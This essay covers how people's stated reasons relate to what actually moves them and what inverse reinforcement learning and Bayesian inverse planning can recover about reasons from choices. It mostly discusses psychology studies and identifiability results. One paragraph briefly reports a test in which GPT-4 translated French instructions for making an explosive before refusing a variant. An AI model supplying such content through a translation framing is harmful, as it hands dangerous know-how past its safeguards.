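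To explain why a person acts, a machine would also have to replace the background facts with her beliefs, since Sam drank petrol because he believed it was gin. The default rules would have to include anything the person counts as a reason for an action, even a superstition that is no reason at all, and the priorities would have to be her own, whether or not anyone could justify them.

Horty's proper scenarios describe an ideal reasoner, but Davidson's toothbrusher acts against his own priorities. To describe him, we would have to record both how he ranks his reasons and how strongly each one moves him. The same distinction applies to exclusion, since Colin may sincerely exclude his book from consideration and still be influenced by it.

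Even if someone reasons perfectly, the logic may not identify the reason she acts on. When Ellen counts out the change while the gossip watches, her rule about honesty does not conflict with her rule about her good name, so both belong to the proper scenario, whichever one moves her. Colin might choose the free local school and say that he thought only of his son. His choice would look the same if his wish to write had made the school seem better than it was, and he might not know that it had.

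## Whether people know the reasons they act on

If Colin's wish to write a book influenced his choice of school without his knowing it, asking him for his reasons would not reveal it. People can also sincerely cite a reason that made no difference to their choice. How often people are wrong about their reasons is a question for psychology, separate from whether reasons affect choices at all.

### Whether reasons affect choice

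Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, argue that people who face a hard decision often look for a reason that would justify one option rather than estimate each option's overall value. By "reasons" they mean any factors that affect a decision, whether or not the person could report them. Their experiments therefore test what influences people's decisions, not whether people know what influenced them.

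In one experiment, 170 people imagined serving on a jury in a custody case. Parent A was average in most respects, with a reasonable rapport with the child. Parent B had a good income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems, a hectic social life and a lot of work travel. When asked which parent should get custody, 64 per cent of one group chose B. When asked which parent they would deny custody, 55 per cent of a separate group also chose B. Denying custody to one parent means awarding it to the other, so the two figures should add up to 100, but they add up to 119. Shafir and colleagues argue that people look for good features when they award custody and bad features when they deny it, and B has more of both. A program would infer that most people prefer B if it learned from the awards, but that most prefer A if it learned from the denials.

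Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, found the same pattern in other choices, such as those between gambles, but it has not replicated well. When Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated eight of the problems with 1,026 people in *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021), two gave similar results, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect. A commentary, *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, objects that a very close replication can mislead if the descriptions have changed in meaning. For example, frequent work travel may not sound the same as it did in 1993. This is a fair point, but it also means that nobody can predict the effect without first finding out how people see each feature now.

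A holiday problem provides stronger evidence. For *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a very cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day, but they could pay $5 to extend it by a day. Some students read that they had passed, some that they had failed, and some that they would learn the result just after the original offer expired.

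| | Passed (67 students) | Failed (67) | Result unknown (66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the holiday | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Don't buy it | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Pay $5 to decide later | 30% | 31% | 61% |

Students can take the holiday as a reward if they have passed, or as a consolation if they have failed. Students who don't know the result have no definite reason to go, although they would probably go either way. The students who wanted a reward may not have been the ones who wanted a consolation, in which case knowing the result would have been useful to them. To check this, Tversky and Shafir asked another 123 students what they would choose after each result, and two thirds made the same choice both times. So only about a third of students had any use for the information, yet 61 per cent were willing to pay for it. Tversky and Shafir say the effect disappears when people first notice what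 they would prefer given each outcome.

Ziano and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Tversky and Shafir's (1992) Disjunction Effect*, reproduced the holiday result in a study of 890 people, but not a companion result about gambling. In the original gambling study, 69 per cent of 98 students accepted a second bet after winning the first and 59 per cent after losing it, but only 36 per cent accepted when they didn't know whether they had won.

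Shafir and colleagues also describe a study in which the experimenters supplied the reason. Business students at Berkeley chose between two universities after seeing what looked like another student's answer. When the other student had picked Northwestern without explanation, 43 per cent picked it too. When the other student had added "I have many relatives in the Chicago area", only 23 per cent did. The added reason seems to have made it harder to justify choosing Northwestern, although it had no bearing on how good the university was. Shafir and colleagues accept that a formal model could accommodate such results afterwards, and they don't propose to abandon models based on value. They recommend thinking about reasons because it led them to look for these effects.

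### Stockings, detergents and job applicants

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argue that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by judging what would plausibly have caused it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies weren't there.

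In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, learning the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

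Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tried to predict when people would be right about what influenced their judgments. Female participants read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor. The experimenters had varied five details in it, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on her interviewer's desk. The participants rated her intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, and said how each detail had affected their ratings. For intelligence, the reported effects had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. For the other three ratings, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. People who never saw the file and guessed what effect such details would have did about as well on every rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people report an influence correctly when it is plausible, and that even then they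 don't do so by looking inward.

They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly, and that a factor that changed a person's choice may still have mattered less than the one the person mentioned.

Another weakness of the file experiment is that each woman saw only one version of the file, so nobody could tell how a detail had affected her individually. The correlations compare the average report with the average effect across just five details. If the spilled coffee put one woman off and made another like the applicant more, and both said so, the averages would not show that both were right.

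### Reasons and the causes behind them

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, raise a different objection to the stocking study. They point out that position may have been correlated with people's choices without causing them. People may have compared the stockings from left to right and switched their preference to the next pair whenever it seemed no worse than the last. A shopper who did this could truthfully deny that she chose a pair because it was on the right. She would still be wrong to say that its finer knit caused her choice, since the pairs were identical.

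Or she may have been right about that too, in a way. Suppose the last pair seemed finer to her and she picked it for that reason. Its supposed fineness was then her motivating reason, just as the supposed gin was Sam's reason for drinking petrol. The position of the stockings helps explain her false impression, but she never treated it as a reason to choose them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly complains that sceptics expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process, when its proper object is the process itself.

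In *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004), the psychologist Bertram Malle reports that people usually explain an intentional action by the agent's reasons, but sometimes by what he calls the causal history of those reasons, such as her upbringing, character or mood. "Jill took the train because flying is dangerous" gives her reason. "Jill took the train because her family are all nervous travellers" gives a cause of that reason, and she need not have thought about her family at all. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007) found that people cite reasons more often, and causal histories less often, when explaining their own actions than when explaining other people's.

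These findings are about how people explain actions, and do not show that the explanations are correct. They do show that a true answer to "Why did you do that?" can give either the person's reason or the causal history of that reason. Anyone who recorded "nervous family" as a consideration Jill weighed would expect her to change her mind if her relatives took up flying. A person who gives her reason but misses its causal history may still be right about the reason.

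This defence does not cover all of Nisbett and Wilson's results. In one study, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. His accent, looks and mannerisms were the same in both versions, but most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. They said these features had made them like him less, but in fact they found the features irritating because they disliked him. An irritating accent is the sort of thing people cite as a reason for disliking someone, so these students seem to have been wrong about the reason itself. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree with Newell and Shanks that much depends on how well researchers measure awareness, but think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influence.

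### Explaining a choice one did not make

Nearly thirty years later, a group at Lund University found a way to catch people giving a reason they could not have acted on. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had never made, sometimes by citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers call this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) present it as a way to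 continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap and were too polite to say so. The result also doesn't seem to depend on the faces being too alike for anyone to care which they got. When Hall and colleagues (2010) tried the same trick with the taste of jam and the smell of tea, people detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. The effect must have a limit, and in *Preference Change Through Choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) jokingly give the choice between cake and death as one of the last cases where standard economics is safe.

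Choice blindness proves that people can invent a reason without realising it, but not that they do so for choices they really made. They might remember their reason when there is one to remember and improvise only when there isn't. Anyone who relies on such reports should still worry, because people's explanations for choices they had made and for choices they hadn't did not differ in emotion, detail or confidence, so a listener could not have told them apart.

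### Reasons as justifications

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer an explanation of why people invent reasons so fluently. They think that we make most decisions by intuition, and that we produce reasons mainly to justify our actions to other people and persuade them to agree. This would explain why people quickly find arguments for their own side and accept them uncritically, but are much more critical of other people's arguments. If reasons evolved for this purpose, they have to be convincing but need not accurately describe what the person was thinking.

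People also think about reasons when they are alone, before they decide, which is a difficulty for Mercier and Sperber. They can answer that someone who does this is preparing to defend herself. Work on reason-based choice gives this answer some support. In some experiments, adding a clearly worse version of an option made people more likely to choose that option, and Shafir and colleagues report that this effect was larger when people expected to have to justify their choice.

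But if people choose what they expect to be able to defend, their justification is part of why they choose it. When the buyer tells her husband "It was plainly better than the other one", she is then also giving part of the reason she bought it. The social theory of reasons therefore allows stated reasons to be true, but it implies that people will tend to state reasons their audience accepts, whether or not those reasons influenced the choice.

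### Comparing reported weights with estimated ones

To find out how accurate people usually are about their reasons, researchers need an independent measure of what moved each person. For *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people per study and had each make 100 choices. In two studies people chose between imaginary homes to rent. In a third they chose between real films, and then had to watch the trailer for one of them. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size or a film's plot. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. To get the independent measure, the researchers estimated which attribute weights and shortcuts best fitted each person's choices.

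They also showed some people's choices to outside observers, who tried to work out each chooser's weights and earned more for correct answers.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
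| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| People who reported their whole method correctly (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These correlations are much higher than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 people who work on decision-making, and on average they predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher.

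The accuracy of people's reports fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory, which predicts accurate reports when the influences are plausible and easy to notice. Size is a plausible reason for choosing a home, and the sizes were on the screen. But the theory does not explain why people were more accurate than the observers. If people only guessed at their own reasons as an outsider would, an outsider who had seen all 100 choices and was paid for accuracy should have done just as well. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation, but admit that people may instead have relied on things they already knew about themselves, such as having always hated small rooms.

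The conditions favoured accurate reports. Participants saw the homes' nine attributes laid out in a table, which people choosing real homes usually don't, and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. The choices were also unlikely to embarrass anyone, whereas an employer might not notice, or might not admit, that a job applicant's accent had affected a hiring decision. Accuracy also varied widely between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others.

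Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, found far less self-knowledge. Only 12.9 per cent of 471 people correctly named the attribute that mattered most in their choices, compared with the roughly 11 per cent expected from picking one of the nine attributes at random. But each participant made only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues settled on 100 after their simulations indicated that they needed a large number, so some of Farber's mismatches may reflect errors in estimating what mattered to people, not errors in what people reported.

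Even an accurate weight does not fully capture a person's reason for a choice. The weight is an average over many choices, and Ellen may care most about honesty in general but be thinking of the gossip this morning. The weight also does not show why an attribute matters. Two people may give the size of a home the same weight, one because he wants room for children and the other because she wants room for parties.

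### When to believe a stated reason

When someone says she acted for a particular reason, her statement is weaker evidence the more likely she would have been to make it even if that reason had not moved her. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a shopper chose a product for its quality, and that 80 per cent of people who choose for quality will say so. If 70 per cent of other shoppers would also say so, because it is the respectable answer, her saying it should raise our estimate only to 53 per cent. If just 10 per cent of the others would say it, our estimate should rise to 89 per cent.

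This is why reasons that sound plausible and reflect well on the speaker are often weak evidence, even from honest people. Ellen may say that she gives correct change because it is honest, but Victor might well say the same. If Victor says that he does it because customers would talk if he gave wrong change, we can be fairly sure that he means it and is right, since few people would invent such an unflattering reason. Confidence and detail add little to the evidence, as the swapped photographs showed.

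A person's stated reason is more credible when she has recently compared options that differed clearly in the feature she mentions, and has nothing to gain by mentioning it. It is less credible when the options were nearly equal, because something trivial may have decided the choice. If much depends on the answer, it is better to change the feature and see whether she chooses differently. Her report is still useful then, because it suggests which feature to change first.

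### Reasons that people make their own

In *Rationalization is Rational* (2020), Fiery Cushman argues that a false account of one's reasons can be useful. People often act from habit, instinct or custom, without reasoning. Afterwards they work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and adopt them. Habits and customs often contain useful information that reasoning cannot reach directly, and Cushman thinks rationalisation extracts some of it. For example, a cook might always rest meat before carving because his mother did. When a guest asks why, he says that it keeps the juices in. This was never his reason, but it may be true, and believing it lets him apply it to meats his mother never cooked.

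But customs can also be bad. An employer who rejects a candidate out of prejudice, then persuades himself that the candidate lacked "polish", has gained a new argument for doing it again. Cushman needs to claim only that rationalisation helps more often than it harms, but that is hard to measure.

There is better evidence that invented reasons last. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, secretly reversed some of people's answers to a political survey. In an experiment with 140 people, participants corrected only about half of the reversals. Their opinions moved towards the false answers and were still different a week later. The change was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments. Because the new opinions came from a trick rather than a useful habit, the experiment supports Cushman's claim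 that rationalising creates reasons, but not his claim that it creates good ones.

If someone endorses a reason only after she has acted, that does not make it the reason she acted on. Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it still applies, and the cook did not rest his first joint of meat to keep the juices in. But he may well rest the next one for that reason, especially once he has told a guest about it and would feel foolish ignoring it.

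Endorsement also matters to anyone who wants to help a person and not just predict what he will do. Suppose Colin says he chose the free school purely for his son's sake, when in fact the book tipped the balance. His account is false, but it expresses how he wants to make such decisions. When the boy changes schools, an adviser who went by Colin's behaviour would give the book some weight, while one who went by his stated reason would leave it out, as Colin promised his wife he would.

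The adviser should not accept every endorsement, since the people in Strandberg's experiment also endorsed the arguments they had just made up. A reasonable test is whether someone keeps the reason after learning how he acquired it. The cook probably would, if he read that resting meat does keep it moist. A voter who found out that somebody had altered her survey answer might drop the argument at once, or might decide that what she had argued was true anyway.

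## What a learner must represent, and what choices can tell it

An adviser who wants to help Colin has to know what moved him and how he would like to decide. A program meant to understand people's reasons needs the same kind of information, and would have to get much of it by watching what they do.

### Two nurses who refuse the same post

Petra and Carol are nurses at the same hospital. In January, a hospital across the city offers each of them a better-paid post, and both refuse. Petra has promised her manager that she will stay until spring. Carol doesn't want the longer commute.

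A program that recorded only these choices could give each nurse a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for leaving. It could predict that both would refuse the same offer again, but not what either would do if the offer changed. A more detailed reward function gives a number to each effect of taking the post, compared with staying:

| Effect of taking the post | Petra | Carol |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | 3 | 3 |
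| Longer journey | −1 | −6 |
| Breaking a promise | −5 | 0 (she made none) |
| Total | −3 | −3 |

The totals are the same, but they change differently:

| | Petra | Carol |
|---|---|---|
| The manager releases Petra from her promise | 2 (accepts) | −3 (refuses) |
| The post moves next door to their present hospital | −2 (refuses) | 3 (accepts) |

So a reward function can distinguish the nurses, as a finer description distinguished the two shopkeepers. But a programmer had to choose the rows and know that leaving no longer breaks a promise once the manager has released Petra. A penalty of 5 for "leaving before spring" would fit Petra's refusal just as well, but would wrongly predict that she still refuses after the release.

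### A record of reasons

A record of the nurses' reasons would contain this information explicitly. It might look like this:

| | Petra's promise | Petra's journey | Carol's journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consideration, as she sees it | She promised to stay until spring | It would be slightly longer | It would take 90 minutes |
| Direction and strength | Against leaving, strong | Against leaving, weak | Against leaving, strong |
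| Cancelled by | A release from her manager | Nothing known | An after-school club for her son |
| Excludes | Her own pay | Nothing | Nothing |
| Value it serves | Keeping faith with her manager | Free time | Looking after her son |
| Did she act on it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does she endorse it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A learner that lacked any of these seven items would make mistakes:

1. The consideration as she sees it. Suppose a new tram has cut Carol's journey to 40 minutes, but she hasn't heard about it. A program that used the true figure would conclude that she can't bear to travel for 40 minutes.
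2. Its direction and strength. Both nurses thought about the pay. A program that recorded only this couldn't tell that they refused in spite of it, or estimate how large a rise would change Carol's mind.
3. What would cancel it. The program would go on expecting Petra to refuse after her manager had released her.
4. What it excludes. If the new hospital raised its offer so that the pay was worth 7 to Petra, her total would be 1, and the reward function would predict that she leaves. But if she takes her promise to rule out leaving for money, she will still refuse.
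5. The value it serves. A program that knew only that Carol dislikes long journeys might recommend a post next door with evening shifts, when nobody could look after her son.
6. Whether she acted on it. Petra would mention her longer journey if someone asked about the drawbacks of the post. A program that took this for the reason she refused would expect a shorter journey to win her over.
7. Whether she would endorse it. Suppose Carol also dreads being the newcomer, and this helped to put her off, although she thinks it a silly reason to turn down a job. A program that didn't record her opinion would keep steering her away from new jobs.

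Many tasks need much less. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a reward function with 360 million parameters, estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent without anyone having to find out why a particular driver avoids hills.

### What a changed offer can show

Suppose a program gives a 50 per cent probability to a nurse's reasons being like Petra's and 50 per cent to their being like Carol's, and then sees her refuse the post. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, a nurse whose total is −3 refuses with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.95. Both kinds of nurse refuse with this probability, so the program's probabilities stay at 50 per cent, and would stay there if she refused the same offer twenty times.

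Then the post moves next door, and she refuses again. The probability of this is 0.88 if she is like Petra and 0.05 if she is like Carol, so

P(like Petra | refuses) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

The answer depends on which possible reasons the program includes. She might distrust the new hospital's management, which would give a total of −3 wherever the post was. If the program had given this explanation a probability of 10 per cent and divided the rest equally, the probability that she is like Petra should now be only 77 per cent.

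Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use changes of this kind to define intention. Roughly, someone intends an outcome of her action if guaranteeing the same outcome under an alternative would make the alternative just as good for her. If Petra could take the new post and still work on her old ward until spring, she would have no reason left to refuse, so she intends to keep her promise by refusing. Guaranteeing her a short journey would not make the post good enough, so avoiding a long journey is not what she intends by refusing.

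Sometimes it takes several reasons together to make a person act. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to save tax, but would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make the alternative as good as the chosen action. Every outcome in the set must be needed for this. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but it isn't needed, so it doesn't belong to the set.

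This test separates Petra's promise from her journey, but it can't always separate a reason someone acted on from one she merely had. A third nurse might have made the same promise as Petra and hate travelling as much as Carol does. Her total would be 3 − 6 − 5 = −8. Removing either obstacle alone would leave the total negative, so she would accept only if both were removed. Under the definition, she intends both to keep her promise and to avoid the journey, even if she thought only of her promise when she refused.

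Ward and colleagues have to assume, to infer intentions from behaviour alone, that the agent responds optimally to every change and shares the observer's picture of what causes what. Changing only one thing is also hard. In one of their tests, the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More probably, the added sentence drew attention to the text's subject. Releasing Petra from her promise could mislead an observer in a similar way, if she took it as a hint that her manager wanted her to go.

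### Rewards when people choose well

The nurses' reward functions had three features, but a learner usually has to consider many more possibilities. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) calculate how much of a reward function remains unknown when a program knows exactly how often a person takes each action in each state, assuming the person chooses well apart from random noise. Suppose Petra decides every month for a year whether to stay. If each month is a state with two actions, her reward function has 24 numbers, one for each action in each month. Her behaviour supplies only 12, because the probabilities of staying and leaving in any month add up to 1. In general, *n* states leave *n* numbers undetermined.

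Cao and colleagues also describe every reward function that fits. Choose any function *v* that assigns a number to each state. Then this reward function produces exactly the observed behaviour:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action *a* in state *s*, λ measures the noise in her choices, and γ is the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum is over all such states. The function *v* measures how good it is to be in a state, counting everything that will follow. Any *v* is consistent with her choices, so the program can't separate what she gets now from what she expects later.

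For example, one reward function might give Petra a large reward in spring for having kept her word. Another might give her a little every month and take it back if she leaves early. With suitable numbers, both predict that she stays. But if she learned that the ward was going to close in February, she would never collect the spring reward, so the first function would predict that she leaves now, while the second might predict that she stays.

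The remedy is to observe her in other circumstances. Cao and colleagues prove that observing her in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect her choices. Observing her twice in the same environment also works if she weighs the future differently each time. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether the environments differ enough. It also shows that no number of experts suffices when the problem includes certain variables outside their control, though the recovered reward may still be good enough to plan with elsewhere. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that can choose the environments itself. If it can also choose where each action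 leads, it needs only a few experiments to learn as much about the reward as anyone could. Nobody can rearrange a nurse's career like this, but a program might get some of the benefit by asking her what she would do in different circumstances.

### Rewards when people make mistakes

These results assume that the program starts with an accurate model of how someone's choices depend on her rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the link between rewards and choices a planner, a function *p* that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. Even given the whole policy, a program still has to find the right pair (p, R) among all those for which p(R) = π.

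Every reward function belongs to some such pair. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores its input and returns π. Carol's behaviour, for instance, fits all of these explanations:

| What Carol wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Short journeys, among other things | Sensibly, with some human errors |
| The exact opposite | So badly that she does what a sensible person with the opposite wants would do |
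| To do whatever she in fact does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She does what she does regardless of what she wants |

Moving the post closer doesn't help, because a Carol who loves long journeys and always chooses badly would accept it too. All four explanations predict the same choice in every situation, so varying the environment can't distinguish them.

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any pair that produces Carol's policy must contain the information in that policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The pairs in which she wants nothing, or wants whatever she does, add only a few lines of code to the policy's program, so they are among the simplest. The pair with opposite wants is about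 as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs.

They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify which of Carol's choices were mistakes and how bad they were. Their evidence includes people's disagreements about what is rational. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the sensible pair the shortest program. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still gives no reason to prefer what Carol wants to its opposite.

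In physics, such ambiguity may be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, points out that two physical theories with identical predictions are equally useful for making predictions. But the ambiguity matters for a machine that is supposed to help Carol, because it should look for jobs nearby if one explanation is right and at the far end of the country if another is.

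People nevertheless judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that people seldom fail at easy things they are trying to do. On that assumption, Carol doesn't love long journeys, since she could easily accept one and doesn't.

What someone considered before she chose can also reveal her goals. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand, and decides to call. She may want his money, or she may be trying to seduce him by letting him win, in which case her reward is exactly the opposite. Both goals lead her to call, but her reasoning distinguishes them. If she worked out from the cards that she would probably win, she wants the money. If she ignored the cards and inferred from Bob's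 confidence that *he* would win, she is trying to seduce him. An observer would still have to interpret her thoughts to know which were about the cards.

### How much assumptions and interventions restore

Any assumption about how people choose will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a mostly accurate model of behaviour is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward function. They work out exactly which errors the common models can tolerate. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors about rewards, but better models reduced those errors. These results make the problem look more manageable than the impossibility theorem alone suggests.

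Comparisons of the kind developers use to train language models have a similar ambiguity. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the log-odds that someone picks option 1 over option 2 as

β(v₁ − v₂) + η

where v₁ and v₂ are the rewards, β is how much attention she pays to their difference, and η is a default tendency to pick option 1. Suppose a nurse keeps her present job on 80 per cent of the occasions when a certain offer comes up, so the log-odds are about 1.4. With β = 1, she may prefer staying by 1.4 and have no default. She may be indifferent and stay out of habit, with a default of 1.4. Or she may prefer the new post by 1 and have a default of 2.4. More comparisons, a larger model or a Bayesian prior won't by themselves show which is right.

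Interventions can reveal some errors but not others. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who learns by trial which of several options tends to work, while a program sees only what she picks. Suppose she mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 20 per cent of the time then seems to her to work 60 per cent of the time, and one that works 60 per cent of the time seems to work 80 per cent. She behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options really work that often, so the program can only guess whether she is biased.

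Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what she already believes. Biechy and colleagues prove that a program can detect it by making her favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while someone with a strong enough confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test cannot distinguish an unbiased person from one whose only error is to miss some successes, because both see the failures in the same way. It also requires someone to cause the failures, which would be hard to justify if the option were a medical treatment.

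*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) is more optimistic. It claims that researchers can recover the values behind a choice in fine detail from the choice alone, if they use a rich Bayesian model of how people value outcomes for themselves and others. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because a model of how values lead to choices is the sort of assumption they say a learner needs. The recovered values are as trustworthy as that model.

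### Inferring beliefs and desires together

One such model, developed by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, treats understanding an action as planning in reverse. The program considers many combinations of goals and beliefs. For each one, it works out what a roughly rational person with that goal and those beliefs would do, and how probable the observed action would be. It then applies Bayes' rule:

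P(goal, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | goal, beliefs) × P(goal, beliefs)

Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. If the program already has data showing that Ben hates anchovies, it should infer that he probably made a mistake. In Carol's case, it could represent two possible explanations, that she hates 40-minute journeys or that she doesn't know about the tram. It would need further evidence to distinguish them, such as what she does after seeing a new timetable.

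Bayesian inverse planning therefore represents the consideration as the person sees it, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning often leaves out. The impossibility result still applies, because the method assumes that her planner is roughly rational. That assumption is reasonable for someone choosing a can of fish, but may be much less reasonable for a gambler.

### Inferring values from other values

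Even a program that interpreted every action correctly would learn only a small part of what people care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same. He infers this from other things the cousin probably values, such as good health.

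His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. She values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu and believes that the vaccine will help. If we know that she wants to avoid the flu, we can predict that she will want the vaccine. If we see her getting vaccinated, we can infer that she wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes to represent such connections as a network, in which the value of an outcome *o* is

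V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

The term r(o) is the value of *o* for its own sake. Each xᵢ is another outcome that *o* might affect, and

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

where ¬ means "not" and the probabilities are the person's own. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 5 per cent with the vaccine and 15 per cent without. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is −5 − (−15) = 10. If she learned that she was already immune, both chances would fall to zero, and so would the value of the vaccine.

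De Font-Reaulx claims that a utility function can't represent this. It can assign numbers to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it can't express that Miriam values the first because of the second. A program that observed her at the clinic might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself and offer her more vaccinations.

De Font-Reaulx's claim is correct if a utility function is just a list of outcomes with a number for each. An economist could reply that decision theory also includes probabilities, and that anyone who knew Miriam's utilities for flu and her beliefs about the vaccine could derive the value of vaccination just as de Font-Reaulx does. The disagreement is then about what a learner should store. De Font-Reaulx wants it to store the basic values and the beliefs that connect other values to them. He accepts that reinforcement learning with a model of the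 world already has the basic tools for this.

His proposal is the main rival to an account based on reasons, because it can answer many "why" questions using only desires and beliefs. Carol's commute fits it very well. The journey matters to her because it would stop her looking after her son, so the network predicts that she would accept the post if he got a place in an after-school club and would refuse a post next door with evening shifts. A record that listed only the commute as her reason would get both predictions wrong.

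### Whether a network of desires can represent a promise

Petra's promise is a harder test. The network has to give breaking it a negative value of its own, such as −5. If she valued keeping it only as a means, say to having enough nurses on the ward, leaving would do no harm when a temporary nurse could replace her. The network would then predict that she goes without asking anyone, but Petra would first ask her manager to release her.

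It can then represent the release. Before the release, Petra is certain that taking the post would break her promise and that staying would not, so the impact is −5. Afterwards, neither would break it, so the impact is 0. The release changes whether leaving counts as breaking a promise. It doesn't change what leaving *causes*, in the way that a vaccine changes the risk of flu, but the network can still include whether leaving breaks the promise as one more belief.

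However, the exact description of what Petra values matters. If she cared about broken promises in general, she would break hers whenever that stopped two colleagues from breaking theirs, which few conscientious people would do. If she valued each promise she kept, she would make easy promises just to keep them. The network does better if it represents her as wanting to avoid breaking a promise herself.

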